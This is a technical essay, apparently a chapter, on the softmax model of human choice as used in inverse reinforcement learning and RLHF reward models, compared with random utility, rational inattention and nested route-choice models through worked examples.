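The soft value counts dawdling as an additional option, so it makes the route with a change look better than Q\* does. It favours the direct train only if the traveller also has a harmless choice there, such as which of two identical seats to take. Skalse and Abate's suggestion makes sense within their formal setting, which gives every state the same set of actions. But an observer who leaves out the choice of seat, as most would, gets the opposite prediction. None of the three models describes the person in the second row, who expects to make mistakes and dislikes their consequences.

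### Comparisons, corrections and other feedback

Demonstrations are only one source of evidence about what a person wants. She may also compare two attempts by a robot, push its arm aside or switch it off. Jeon and colleagues apply the softmax formula to all of these by treating each as a choice from a set of options, which they call a reward-rational choice. The observer has to specify the options the person had and a "grounding", a rule that links each option to a path of the robot or to a probability distribution over paths. The probability of option c is then

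P(c) ∝ exp(β × average reward of the paths that c stands for)

| Feedback | Options | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every possible path | That path |
| Comparison | The two paths shown | That path |
| Correction | Every possible push | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switching off | Switch off or do nothing | Stopping where it is, or carrying on |
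| Instruction | Everything she might have said | All paths that fit the words, with equal probability |
| Praise or punishment | Praise or punish | The robot's path for praise, the path she expected for punishment |

The entry for punishment follows experiments in which people judged a robot against their expectations and not on an absolute scale.

The options a person didn't choose affect what a robot should infer from her instruction. Suppose a robot can stand still, walk around a pond or wade through it, and its owner tells it not to go into the water. Standing still would obey the instruction, but she could also have said "stand still". The robot considers two possibilities equally likely: either walking around is worth 2 to her and standing still 0, or the other way round. In both cases, "do not go into the water" stands for an even mixture of walking around and standing still, with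 an average reward of 1. "Stand still" is worth 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. At β = 1, she therefore gives the vaguer instruction with probability 0.73 in the first case and 0.27 in the second. After hearing it, the robot should be 73% confident that she wants it to walk around.

To make this inference, the robot has to guess which options its owner had, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess can make the inference worse. If the owner switches the robot off and her only alternative was to do nothing, the robot learns that she prefers stopping to carrying on. If she could also have nudged it onto a better path, it also learns that she thought stopping was better than a nudge. Jeon and colleagues call this choice between kinds of feedback a "meta-choice".

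The robot combines several pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind if some are more reliable than others. It can also ask for whichever kind it expects to be most informative. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were best at the start and comparisons were better for refining later. A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it provides at most one bit of information, whereas a demonstration selects one path among many.

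But the common formula makes it easy to miss how the models differ. Jeon and colleagues present Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning as an exact instance of the formula, with whole paths as the options. Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood instead uses Q\* at each action, a variant that Jeon and colleagues mention in a footnote. The two versions give different probabilities for the three equal routes.

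### Learning from comparisons of answers

With two options, the formula becomes

P(option 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂)))

Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons. AI developers use it to train language models in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the formula makes the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

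The probability of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference in their scores. At β = 1, the model predicts that annotators will prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time if it leads by 1 point and 88% of the time if it leads by 2. This makes the model testable. If annotators prefer answer X to answer Y 73% of the time, and Y to Z 73% of the time, they should prefer X to Z 88% of the time.

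No choices remain after a finished answer, so the Q\*, causal-entropy and path models all reduce to the same formula here. They can differ again if annotators compare short clips of a robot that has not finished its task. An annotator may judge only what happens in the clip, or she may also consider how well the robot could do afterwards. In the second case, her judgement depends on whether she imagines the robot acting perfectly from then on.

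According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026), developers usually treat β as a constant. As in inverse reinforcement learning, a constant β only sets the scale of what is learned. Horter and colleagues instead ask a language model how likely it is that a cognitive bias explains the annotator's choice, and lower β when that likelihood is high.

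Suppose three out of four annotators prefer a biased answer to a sound one. With β fixed at 1, the biased answer scores 1.10 points higher. If β is 0.1 for each choice of the biased answer and 0.9 for the choice of the sound one, the sound answer scores 1.68 points higher. But the formula is then no longer a model of how people choose, because it gives the biased answer a 46% chance of being chosen and the sound answer an 82% chance, which add up to more than 100%. The varying β instead weights each judgement by how much the developer trusts it.

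Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to elicit known biases. In most of their tests, they marked the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the sound one. Language models trained with the varying β chose the sound answer more often than those trained without it. This shows that the weights can counteract biases that a language model can detect. But the researchers generated the preferences themselves, and the method has not yet been tested on the less orderly mistakes of real annotators.

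## Why choices might follow the softmax formula

The Q\*, causal-entropy and path models apply the softmax formula to different values, but using any of them requires a reason to expect choices to follow the formula. Researchers have derived it from an observer's ignorance, from a rule about how removing one option affects the others, from payoffs that the observer cannot see, and from the effort of gathering information or thinking. These derivations can give identical probabilities but have different implications for whether the driver ever makes a mistake.

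### From a cautious forecast to a claim about the driver

The maximum-entropy derivation limits the worst-case log-loss of an observer who knows only some averages, and it requires no assumption about how the driver thinks. Ziebart and colleagues advise treating the utilities in their 2010 model as "potentials" for inferring the probabilities of decisions, although they also describe the model as a softened version of optimal decision theory.

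The difference matters when the roads change. The driver with routes of 10, 20 and 30 minutes averaged 15 minutes, which gave a weight of −0.083 per minute. Suppose the 10-minute route closes. An observer who treats the weight as her reward predicts that she will take the 20-minute route on 70% of trips. But he does not know her new average, and without one the highest-entropy forecast is 50% for each remaining route. If she turns out to take the 30-minute route every day, the loss per trip is 1.19 for the 70% forecast and 0.69 for the even one. Only the even forecast has the worst-case guarantee. To predict 70%, the observer must also assume that her weight per minute stays the same when a road closes. That assumption about the driver is plausible, but it does not follow from maximum entropy.

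An accurate forecast also does not show that the driver chooses at random. She may take the 10-minute route in dry weather, the 20-minute route in rain and the 30-minute route when she has an errand on the way. If these circumstances occur in the predicted proportions, the forecast is well calibrated for an observer who knows nothing about them, even though she has a reason for every choice. In *Quantal Choice Analysis*, the economist Daniel McFadden (1976) noted that researchers can use, or misuse, the softmax formula, which economists call the multinomial logit model, without any theory of choice behind it.

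The cautious forecast also depends on how one scores forecasters. Lee, Choi and Oh, in *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning*, replaced Shannon entropy with a form of Tsallis entropy. For a single choice, it is

W = ½(1 − Σ pᵢ²)

Like Shannon entropy, it is zero when one option is certain and highest when all options are equally likely. But maximising it gives a different policy, called sparsemax:

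P(a) = max(Q(a)/α − τ, 0)

Here α sets the weight on entropy, and τ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Probability now falls linearly as value falls, and options with low enough values get a probability of exactly zero. For values of 0, −0.5 and −1.5 with α = 1, sparsemax gives probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0%. The softmax formula with β = 1 gives 55%, 33% and 12%.

The two entropies also disagree about the driver with three routes.

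| Average trip | Entropy | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Shannon | 62% | 27% | 12% |
| 15 minutes | Tsallis | 58% | 33% | 8% |
| 13 minutes | Shannon | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| 13 minutes | Tsallis | 70% | 30% | 0% |

Lee and colleagues prove that the Tsallis solution also has a worst-case guarantee, but for the Brier score, which is half the sum of squared differences between the forecast and what happened. Under log-loss, the observer's loss is infinite if he rules out a route and the driver then takes it. Under the Brier score, if he forecasts 70%, 30% and 0% and she takes the 30-minute route, he loses only 0.79, so he can rule that route out without risking an infinite loss. Only the penalty for the observer's errors changes between the last two rows of the table, so his forecast of 5% or zero is not by itself evidence about how the driver chooses.

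For the commuter's four routes, the Tsallis solution is 20% motorway, 40% high street, 10% river road and 30% back streets. These exactly match the shares she recorded, while the Shannon solution is slightly off, but ten trips are far too few to count as evidence for Tsallis entropy. Lee and colleagues tested their method on simulated control tasks, where it earned higher average returns than existing imitation methods. This supports using it to train machines but doesn't show which formula people follow.

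In *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019) kept Shannon entropy but gave the entropy of the choice in each state its own weight, μ(s). In the example of three equal routes, two of which share a first step, the causal-entropy model gives the separate route a third of the trips. Halving the weight on the later choice between the two routes that share a first step raises the separate route's share to 41%. They estimate the weights along with the reward, and report better results than the standard model on taxi routes and in a simulated grid. They too prove a worst-case guarantee, for a log-loss weighted in the same way. Each of these entropies has its own guarantee, so having one is no reason to prefer any of them as a description of people.

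### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959, the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed an assumption close to the one missing from the closed-road example. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, credit him with introducing the softmax formula for more than two options. Luce's axiom, also known as independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the ratio of two options' probabilities to be the same in every set that contains both. If a driver takes the 20-minute route 2.3 times as often as the 30-minute route when all three routes are open, she must still do so when the 10-minute route is closed.

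The softmax formula follows in a few lines if every option has a positive probability. Pick any option z as a reference and define

w(x) = P(x) / P(z)

By the axiom, w(x) does not depend on what else is available. Within any set A, the probabilities are therefore proportional to the weights w, and they must sum to 1:

P(x from A) = w(x) / Σ w(y)

where the sum runs over the options y in A. Any positive number is the exponential of something, so one can define v(x) = log w(x) and write the result as exp v(x) / Σ exp v(y).

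Under the axiom, each option has a weight that stays the same when other options are added or removed. Writing that weight as the exponential of v is only notation. The axiom does not imply that v is a linear function of minutes and turns, or that a higher v makes the driver better off. For example, if she chooses routes with probabilities proportional to 1/minutes, her choices satisfy the axiom, with v equal to minus the logarithm of the time. She takes a 20-minute route twice as often as a 40-minute one. If roadworks add 20 minutes to both, the ratio falls to 1.5. If v were linear in minutes, the same delay on both routes would leave the ratio unchanged.

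The two models also apply the axiom to different options. In the path model, it covers whole routes, so if the river road closes, the ratio of high street trips to motorway trips stays the same. In the Q\* model, the axiom holds at each junction but can fail for whole routes. Suppose that each minute has a reward of −1 and each turn −2, and that β is 0.25. Closing the river road does not change the value of driving to the junction, because the river road was never the best route from there. The motorway therefore keeps its 38% share, and all the river road's trips move to the high street and the back streets. The ratio of high street trips to motorway trips rises from 1.04 to 1.21.

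Luce's derivation, unlike maximum entropy, includes a claim that observation can refute. But it does not explain why choices vary from day to day, so an observer cannot use it to determine whether an unusual trip was a mistake.

### Payoffs that the observer cannot see

Random utility theory explains the variation without assuming that the driver chooses randomly or makes mistakes. Each option has a measured payoff vᵢ and a hidden payoff εᵢ. The driver knows both and always takes the option with the highest total. The hidden payoffs might come from a parking space, a quiet road where she can make a phone call, or the view. They change from trip to trip, so her choices look random to an observer who sees only travel time and turns.

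McFadden developed this theory into a practical model of choice, set out in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). To obtain the softmax formula, one assumes that the hidden payoffs are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, also called a type 1 extreme-value distribution. The chance that a Gumbel variable is below x is

F(x) = exp(−exp(−x))

and its density is f(x) = exp(−x) exp(−exp(−x)).

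Suppose option i has hidden payoff x. It wins if every other option's hidden payoff is below x + vᵢ − vⱼ. Averaging over x gives

P(i) = ∫ f(x) Π F(x + vᵢ − vⱼ) dx

where the product runs over the other options. Multiplying the terms together gives

P(i) = ∫ exp(−x) exp(−S exp(−x)) dx, where S = Σ exp(vⱼ − vᵢ)

and the sum includes i itself. With t = exp(−x), this becomes the integral of exp(−St) from zero to infinity, which is 1/S. Therefore

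P(i) = exp(vᵢ) / Σ exp(vⱼ)

The same assumption produces log-sum-exp. The best total is below m exactly when every option's total is below m, so its probability of being below m is the product of the options' probabilities, which equals F(m − log Σ exp vⱼ). The best total is therefore also a Gumbel variable, shifted by log Σ exp vⱼ. An unshifted Gumbel variable averages about 0.577. If we subtract this average from each hidden payoff, the driver's average payoff from choosing the best option is exactly log Σ exp vⱼ.

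This average is the same whichever option wins. An option with a low measured payoff must have had a large hidden payoff to win, and for Gumbel variables the two offset each other exactly. When the driver takes option i, its hidden payoff therefore averages

log Σ exp vⱼ − vᵢ = −log P(i)

This is the surprise of the choice. Averaged over all options, the hidden payoff she collects equals the entropy of her choice probabilities.

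Multiplying the hidden payoffs by 1/β gives the formula with inverse temperature β, so a smaller β means that the payoffs the observer can't see vary more. At β = 1, hidden payoffs have a standard deviation of 1.28 units of reward. The commuter's fitted weight was −0.26 per minute, so the standard deviation of a route's hidden payoff is equivalent to about five minutes of driving.

No other distribution of independent hidden payoffs leads to the softmax formula in general. Matějka and McKay attribute the proof to McFadden and to Yellott, and add that there is no clear economic or psychological reason for the hidden payoffs to have this distribution. The natural alternative is the normal distribution. If the measured payoffs of two options differ by 1, the driver takes the worse one 27% of the time under the softmax formula and 29% of the time under normal hidden payoffs with the same variance.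 If they differ by 8, the probabilities are about 3 in 10,000 under the softmax formula and 5 in a million under the normal model. The choice of distribution therefore matters most for rare actions.

### Bus engines and choices over time

In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) extended random utility to sequences of choices. He studied Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, who decided each month whether to replace each bus's engine. Operating costs rise with an engine's mileage, and replacement resets the mileage to zero. If mileage were all that mattered, the optimal policy would be to replace each engine once its mileage passed a fixed threshold. But Zurcher replaced engines at mileages ranging from 82,400 to 387,300.

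One could keep the threshold model and add random error to his decisions. Rust rejected this as internally inconsistent, because the model would assume that Zurcher optimises while the statistics assumed that he randomly fails to. The same objection applies to the Q\* model, whose driver fails to anticipate her own randomness. A person could really misjudge herself in this way, but then the inconsistency is a psychological claim that needs evidence. Rust instead assumed that Zurcher knew things about the engines that the odometer did not show. His model needs three assumptions:

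- **Additive payoffs.** The payoff of action a in state s is r(s, a) + ε(a), with a separate hidden payoff for each action.
- **Conditional independence.** The next observed state depends on the current observed state and the action, but not on the hidden payoffs. The next hidden payoffs depend at most on the next observed state.
- **Extreme-value distribution.** The hidden payoffs are independent Gumbel variables with an average of zero.

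The optimal value of a state, once the hidden payoffs are known, is

V(s, ε) = maxₐ [Q(s, a) + ε(a)]

where Q(s, a) is the measured payoff plus the discounted average value of what follows. By conditional independence, the hidden payoffs at s contain no information about the future, so this average depends only on s and a. By the extreme-value assumption, the average of V(s′, ε′) over the hidden payoffs at s′ is log Σ exp Q(s′, a′). If V(s′) stands for this average, these equations for Q and V are the soft Bellman recursion. The chance that action a has the highest total is given by the softmax formula applied to Q, so the policy is also that of the causal-entropy model.

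| Quantity | Causal-entropy model | Rust's model |
|---|---|---|
| V(s) | Highest total of average reward and entropy | Average value of the state before the person sees the hidden payoffs |
| −log π(a \| s) | Surprise of the action | Average hidden payoff of the action when the person takes it |
| Entropy of the choice | Bonus for randomising | Average hidden payoff from choosing well |
| 1/β | Weight on entropy | Scale of the hidden payoffs |

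In the example of the bridge that sometimes closes, the driver's average measured reward was −1.64 and the entropy of her choices was 0.72. In Rust's model, the 0.72 is what she gains on an average trip by responding to things the observer cannot see. At the closed gate, waiting has a measured reward of −2 and the detour −3. She takes the detour 27% of the time. Her hidden reward averages 1.31 when she takes the detour and 0.31 when she waits. With either choice, the measured and hidden rewards add up to an average of −1.69, which is the soft value of the gate.

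Rust also introduced the nested fixed point algorithm, which searches for the parameters with the highest likelihood and solves the recursion again for each trial value. The causal-entropy algorithm, published 23 years later, has the same two loops. Rawat and Rust call the causal-entropy model "nearly isomorphic" to Rust's. They mention that another group rederived the causal-entropy policy from Gumbel shocks as recently as 2024.

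The shared equations do not make the assumptions behind Rust's model any more plausible. Rust himself called conditional independence a strong assumption. It rules out hidden circumstances that last. If Zurcher hears a knocking noise in an engine and decides to wait, the noise will probably still be there next month. Commuters have lasting tastes as well. Suppose half of all drivers always take the river road for the view and half always take the high street. A model with conditional independence can match the even split. But if a driver takes the river road on Monday, the model still gives a 50% chance that the same driver will take it on Tuesday, when the correct probability is 100%.

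Rawat and Rust attribute the assumptions of conditional independence and extreme-value hidden payoffs largely to computational convenience. Without conditional independence, the state would have to include the hidden payoffs. If the hidden payoffs were normally distributed, neither the choice probabilities nor the values would have a simple formula. Bayesian simulation methods can relax both assumptions, but they require more computation.

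### Costly information and costly thought

Matějka and McKay drop Rust's assumption that a driver always knows what is best for her. In their theory of rational inattention, she doesn't know how good each option is, but she can learn more by checking a map, asking a colleague or listening to the traffic news. She decides what to look into and how thoroughly. Learning lowers her payoff by an amount proportional to the expected reduction in the entropy of her beliefs. If she learns by asking yes-or-no questions, this amount is proportional to the expected number of questions she needs.

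Let 1/β be the price per nat of information. Two different pieces of information that lead to the same action would be a waste, so her choice itself reveals everything she learned. Matějka and McKay prove that her probability of choosing option i when the true payoffs are v₁, v₂ and so on is

P(i | v) = P₀(i) exp(βvᵢ) / Σ P₀(j) exp(βvⱼ)

P₀(i) is her overall probability of choosing option i, averaged over all the payoffs she considers possible. It depends on her beliefs and on how hard information is for her to get. If she has no prior reason to distinguish between the options, the P₀ terms are equal and cancel, leaving the plain softmax formula.

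Suppose one of two roads is better by 1, she thinks each is equally likely to be the better one, and β is 1. She then chooses the better road 73% of the time. This raises her average payoff by 0.23 compared with guessing, but she loses 0.11 by gathering the information. If she gathered more information to choose more accurately, she would lose more than she gained.

Now suppose she initially believes that road A is better with probability 0.7. She then takes road A on 93% of all trips, and she takes road B on only 16% of the days when it is better. An observer who applied the plain softmax formula to those days would infer that road A is better by 1.6, although it is worse by 1. If her initial probability for road A is 0.73 or higher, checking is no longer worth the effort, and she always takes road A. An observer may therefore mistake a habit based on old beliefs for a strong preference.

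The result also depends on measuring information by entropy, as Matějka and McKay stress. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) showed that, for a given prior, rational inattention with other information costs can reproduce any random utility model with additive hidden payoffs. Assuming an entropy cost therefore selects the softmax formula from a large family of alternatives, just as assuming a Gumbel distribution does in random utility theory, and this assumption requires separate justification.

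Rawat and Rust point out that rational inattention is a theory of a single choice. In a sequence of choices, information obtained today is still useful tomorrow. A commuter who has just moved to town might spend her first week comparing roads and take the best one after that. Her choices would become more accurate over time, while a softmax policy with fixed values and a fixed β never improves. A full theory would need to include her current beliefs in the state and update them after every trip. Rational inattention therefore supports the softmax formula for one-off choices but does not lead to the soft Bellman recursion.

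Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, model a decision as a change from initial choice probabilities p₀ to final probabilities p. They derive the information-processing cost of a decision from three axioms: the cost of narrowing down to an event depends only on the event's probability, narrowing down in two stages has the same total cost as doing it all at once, and less probable events cost more. If narrowing down to an event of probability q costs f(q), the second axiom requires f(qr) = f(q) + f(r), and the only functions that satisfy all three axioms are −(1/β) log q for positive β. For example, narrowing eight equally likely routes down to one costs three times as much as narrowing two down to one.

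The agent then maximises its average payoff minus the average cost of moving from p₀ to p:

Σ p(i) U(i) − (1/β) Σ p(i) log(p(i) / p₀(i))

The solution is p(i) ∝ p₀(i) exp(βU(i)). When β is zero, the agent cannot deliberate and chooses according to its initial probabilities, p₀. As β grows, its choices approach perfect optimisation. The formula matches Matějka and McKay's, except that Ortega and Braun take p₀ as given instead of deriving it from the agent's beliefs.

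Ortega and Braun motivate the logarithm with physics. Confining a gas molecule to a fraction p of its box at constant temperature takes work proportional to −log p, and any real decision-maker is a physical system whose states must change when it decides. But they allow the penalty per unit of information to differ between devices, so physics does not determine β. The axioms also don't account for how hard a problem is. The penalty for moving from even odds to 90% confidence is 0.37/β whether the driver is comparing 5 minutes with 6 or adding up two long lists of delays, though the real mental effort probably differs.

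Treating entropy as a reduction in mental effort also changes the predictions for sequences of choices. Suppose we apply the formula at each choice in turn, with equal initial probabilities, and subtract the effort of later thought from later values. In the two-room example, the four worthless exits of room B have a combined value of log(¼ × 4), or zero, instead of log 4. At β = 1 the person enters room B 27% of the time, compared with 60% under the causal-entropy model. The traveller who might miss a connection takes the direct train 54% of the time, compared with 37% under the ordinary soft value. Extra choices no longer make a plan more attractive merely by existing. For deterministic tasks, this is the relative-entropy model whose reference is a person choosing at random at each point.

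Ortega and Braun give their formula two interpretations. It gives the distribution with the highest entropy for a given average payoff, which they regard as a principle for estimation. It also gives the distribution with the highest average payoff for a given entropy, which they regard as a principle for a decision-maker with limited resources. The mathematics is the same whether the observer has limited knowledge or the driver can only work out so much.

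### What the entropy term stands for

How best to help the driver depends on which interpretation is correct. At the closed gate, she waits 73% of the time, and the entropy of this choice is 0.58. Suppose a navigation system takes over the decision and always has her wait.

| Why she sometimes takes the detour | What the entropy of 0.58 represents | Was the detour a mistake? | Effect of always waiting |
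|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden payoffs | Average benefit the observer cannot see | No | Worse by 0.31 |
| She enjoys variety for its own sake | Pleasure in randomising | No | Worse by 0.31 |
| Random error | Nothing of value | Yes | Better by 0.27 |
| Costly thought | Effort she saved | Yes, but avoiding it would have cost too much | Better by 0.38 |

The last row assumes even initial odds, in which case she spends 0.11 on thinking. The navigation system saves her this in addition to the 0.27 from better choices. Read literally, the entropy bonus in the causal-entropy model means that she enjoys variety, but Rawat and Rust doubt this reading. No answer follows from maximum entropy or Luce's axiom, because neither implies anything about her welfare.

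Records of ordinary trips cannot distinguish between the explanations in the table, because they all predict 73%, but a change in circumstances might. Suppose a large sign at the gate shows the exact delay on each route. If the driver takes the detour because comparing the routes is too much trouble, she should nearly always wait once the sign is up. If she takes it because she sometimes has an errand on that road, and she already knew the delays, the sign should make no difference.

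Versions of the information-cost theory predict different responses to higher stakes. If all the measured costs double, a driver who pays a fixed price per unit of information buys more of it, and she waits 88% of the time. Matějka and McKay contrast her with a driver whose capacity for information is fixed. That driver would still wait only 73% of the time, however much the detour cost her. An observer who assumed a fixed β would wrongly conclude from her choices that the cost difference between waiting and the detour had not changed.

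## Similar and duplicate options

Luce derived the softmax formula from his axiom, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the formula in turn implies the axiom. For any two options i and j in the same set,

P(i) / P(j) = [exp(βvᵢ) / Σ exp(βvₖ)] / [exp(βvⱼ) / Σ exp(βvₖ)] = exp(β(vᵢ − vⱼ))

The sums cancel, so no other option affects the ratio. A new option therefore takes the same proportion of trips from every existing one, however closely it resembles some of them.

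The standard counterexample is a traveller who chooses between a car and a red bus. In *Nested logit*, Bierlaire gives both the same travel time and assumes nothing else affects the choice, so the formula gives each a probability of one half. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. All three options have the same value, so the formula now gives each a probability of one third, and the car's share falls from a half to a third. But a traveller who doesn't care about colour should still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time.

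The softmax formula goes wrong here because, in random utility theory, it requires an independent hidden payoff for each option. Whatever makes the traveller prefer the bus on a given day, such as a book she wants to finish, applies equally to both buses. Under the formula, however, the blue bus is a second, independent chance that a bus will suit her, so adding it raises the average payoff of her best option by log 3 − log 2, or about 0.41. At the commuter's fitted weight of −0.26 per minute, that is equivalent to cutting 1.6 minutes from every journey, even though the buses differ only in colour.

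The plain formula also leads to wrong inferences. If half of travellers drive and a quarter take each bus, an observer who uses the formula concludes that the car is worth 0.69 more than either bus, although all three are equally good. If the company then withdraws the blue bus, the observer predicts that two thirds of travellers will drive, but only half do.

### Listing an action twice

In a sequence of choices, a duplicate action also alters earlier decisions. Copying action a adds a second exp(βQ(s, a)) to the sum inside the soft value. That term is a fraction π(a | s) of the original sum, so the soft value rises by

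(1/β) log(1 + π(a | s))

The rise is at most (log 2)/β, which it reaches when a was the only action.

In the example of the bridge that sometimes closes, with β = 1, the driver waits at the closed gate 73% of the time and takes the detour 27% of the time. If an analyst lists waiting with the engine on and waiting with the engine off as separate actions, each with a reward of −2, the detour's share falls to 16%. The gate's soft value rises from −1.69 to −1.14, so the driver also takes the bridge on 68% of trips instead of 66%, although neither she nor the roads have changed. If real drivers wait at 73% of closed gates, counting both kinds of waiting, an observer using the longer list infers that waiting is better than the detour by 0.31 instead of 1.

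The effect can build up over a journey. Suppose two roads have ten segments each and the same total reward, but the map lists the left and right lanes of each segment of the second road as separate actions. The second road then has 1,024 possible sequences of actions and the first has one, so the causal-entropy model predicts that 99.9% of trips will take the second. Raising β leaves the odds at 1,024 to 1, because it shrinks the rise in soft value but makes the driver more sensitive to value by the same factor. If drivers actually use the roads equally, the fitted reward has to make each two-lane segment worse by (log 2)/β. In the Q\* model, copying an option doesn't change the maximum, so duplicates matter only at the choice the driver currently faces, and she takes the two-lane road two thirds of the time.

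An analyst who recognises exact copies of an action can correct for them. In Ortega and Braun's formula, an action's probability is proportional to p₀(i) exp(βU(i)), where p₀(i) is its initial probability. Dividing the original action's initial probability among its copies keeps their total probability the same as before. Most real options are similar but not identical, and it is harder to say how much each should count.

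### When two routes are nearly one

This bears on the example of three equal routes, two of which share their first step. Ziebart and colleagues count the Q\* model's 50–25–25 split as a defect and prefer the path model's equal thirds. Transport researchers use almost the same example to argue the opposite. *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis* (Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger, 2015) discusses a version in which two of the routes separate only shortly before the destination, and one would expect half the drivers to take the third.

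Which answer is right depends on how much of their hidden payoff the two routes have in common. Suppose that roadworks, views and other unseen circumstances add up evenly along every road, that all three routes are equally long, and that the totals follow a normal distribution. If two of the routes share a fraction ρ of their length, the separate route is best with probability

1/4 + arcsin((1 + ρ)/2) / (2π)

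The probability of taking the separate route is 33% if the other two routes share nothing, 38% if they share half their length, 45% if they share nine tenths and 50% if they are the same road. An equal split among the three routes is therefore suitable when the other two part early, and a 50–25–25 split when they part late.

The Q\* model gives 50–25–25 in both cases because its probabilities depend on where routes branch, not on how much road they share. Ziebart and colleagues were right that this is arbitrary, but overlap has no effect in their own model.

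Routes can be similar in ways other than shared length. Frejinger and Bierlaire (2006) let routes share an unobserved part of their utility if they use the same easily identifiable main roads. This approach, combined with a correction for overlap, fitted GPS records from the Swedish city of Borlänge significantly better than the correction alone. Tran and colleagues also distinguish overlap from other kinds of correlation. A correction for overlap doesn't account for a driver's lasting tastes, which make her own trips resemble one another, or for congestion, which makes her choice depend on other drivers.

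### Nested and recursive logit

Nested logit, which dates from the 1970s, puts similar options into a group called a nest. The value of a nest is

V = μ log Σ exp(vᵢ/μ)

where μ lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller the more the options' hidden payoffs have in common. If the car and both buses have value 0, the nest of buses is worth μ log 2, and the traveller drives with probability 1/(1 + 2^μ). This is one third at μ = 1, 41% at μ = 0.5, and close to one half when μ is near zero. Observed choices can determine μ, but the analyst has to decide which options belong together. Independence of irrelevant alternatives still holds inside each nest.

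A road network has too many routes to sort by hand. In *A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set*, Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom (2013) modelled a trip as a series of choices between road links. Zimmermann and Frejinger (2019), in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, trace the idea of avoiding a list of paths to a 1971 traffic model by Dial. The 2013 model, known as recursive logit, is equivalent to a plain softmax over infinitely many paths. On a road network it is therefore equivalent to the path model and mishandles overlap in the same way.

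To correct for this, Fosgerau and his co-authors added a feature called link size, which reflects the expected flow on each link. With it, the model can penalise roads that many routes share. Link size enters the reward like any other feature, so it adds little computation. But the analyst has to calculate it beforehand from assumed weights on travel time and turns, and recalculate it whenever the network changes. Otherwise the model predicts proportional substitution again. The weight on link size also doesn't measure a preference, since a driver has no reason to dislike a road because other routes use it too.

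The 2015 paper instead gives the hidden payoffs after each link k their own scale μₖ:

V(k) = μₖ log Σ exp((v(a | k) + V(a)) / μₖ)

Here v(a | k) is the reward for turning from link k onto link a. In one example, six routes form two groups of three, and one route gets 54% of trips. If that route closes, under independence of irrelevant alternatives each remaining route's share of trips must rise by 118%. In the nested model, the shares of the two remaining routes in the same group rise by 151% each, and the shares of the three routes in the other group rise by 93% each.

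This flexibility makes the model harder to compute. The exponentials of the soft values solve a system of linear equations when there is a single scale, but the system becomes nonlinear when the scales differ. Mai and colleagues needed about 100 iterations to solve it to high precision, even from a good starting point. Estimating a separate scale for each of more than 7,000 links was impossible, so they made the scale depend on travel time, link size and the number of outgoing links. The scales also miss some kinds of overlap. Suppose two of three equal routes leave home separately and merge later, with no further choices after that. The scale on the shared stretch then has no effect, and each route still gets a third of the probability. Link size can penalise that stretch.

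Mai and his co-authors tested both corrections on 1,832 car trips in Borlänge. They fitted each model to a random 80% of the trips and calculated the average of −log P for the rest, where lower values are better. They repeated this for 40 random splits.

| | Without link size | With link size |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive logit | 3.392 | 3.252 |
| Nested recursive logit | 3.336 | 3.204 |

On these roads, adding link size alone multiplies the typical probability of a held-out route by 1.15. Varying the scales alone takes more computation and multiplies it by only 1.06. Using both multiplies it by 1.21.

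The corrections also changed the inferred reward. In the estimates from all the trips, the penalty for a left turn relative to travel time barely changed between the plainest model and the fullest, but the relative penalty for each additional link, which discourages routes with many crossings, fell by 36%. Some of the link penalty in the plain model may have come from the effect of overlap rather than a dislike of crossings.

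Tran and colleagues describe a newer alternative, perturbed utility route choice, which divides a flow of travellers over all the links at once. A convex penalty keeps the flow from all going to one route, and routes that share a link interact through the flow on that link. The analyst doesn't have to list paths or nests, but the model represents flows instead of one driver's successive decisions.

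### Generalised causal entropy

In 2019, Tien Mai and colleagues published a generalised causal-entropy model that brought varying scales to inverse reinforcement learning through entropy weights μ(s). On a deterministic network, it gives the same recursion as nested recursive logit, with μ(s) as the scale. The model also covers random transitions, since it averages over the next state before applying the formula. It needs a second set of parameters, with features that the analyst has to choose. For road data, Mai and colleagues used link size and the numbers of incoming and outgoing links.

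They trained the standard and generalised models on 80% of 1,832 taxi trips and tested them on the rest. The total log-probability of the test trips rose from −566.4 under the standard model to −523.4 under the generalised one. The standard model's most likely route agreed with the recorded route on at least 90% of the links for 63.5% of test trips, compared with 67.1% for the generalised model.

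The number of trips and the road features suggest that these are the Borlänge data again. If so, the result is not independent confirmation. Only the generalised model used link size, so some of the improvement may come from that extra information. Mai and colleagues also report a gain in log-probability from −533.1 to −241.9 in a simulated grid, but the demonstrators there followed an optimal policy, so the gain is not evidence about how people treat similar routes.

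### Weighting paths by similarity

A robot arm moves through a continuous space, where almost every path has countless near-copies. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, divide the weight of each path by a measure of how many similar paths surround it:

P(path) ∝ exp(reward of path) / Σ s(path, other path)

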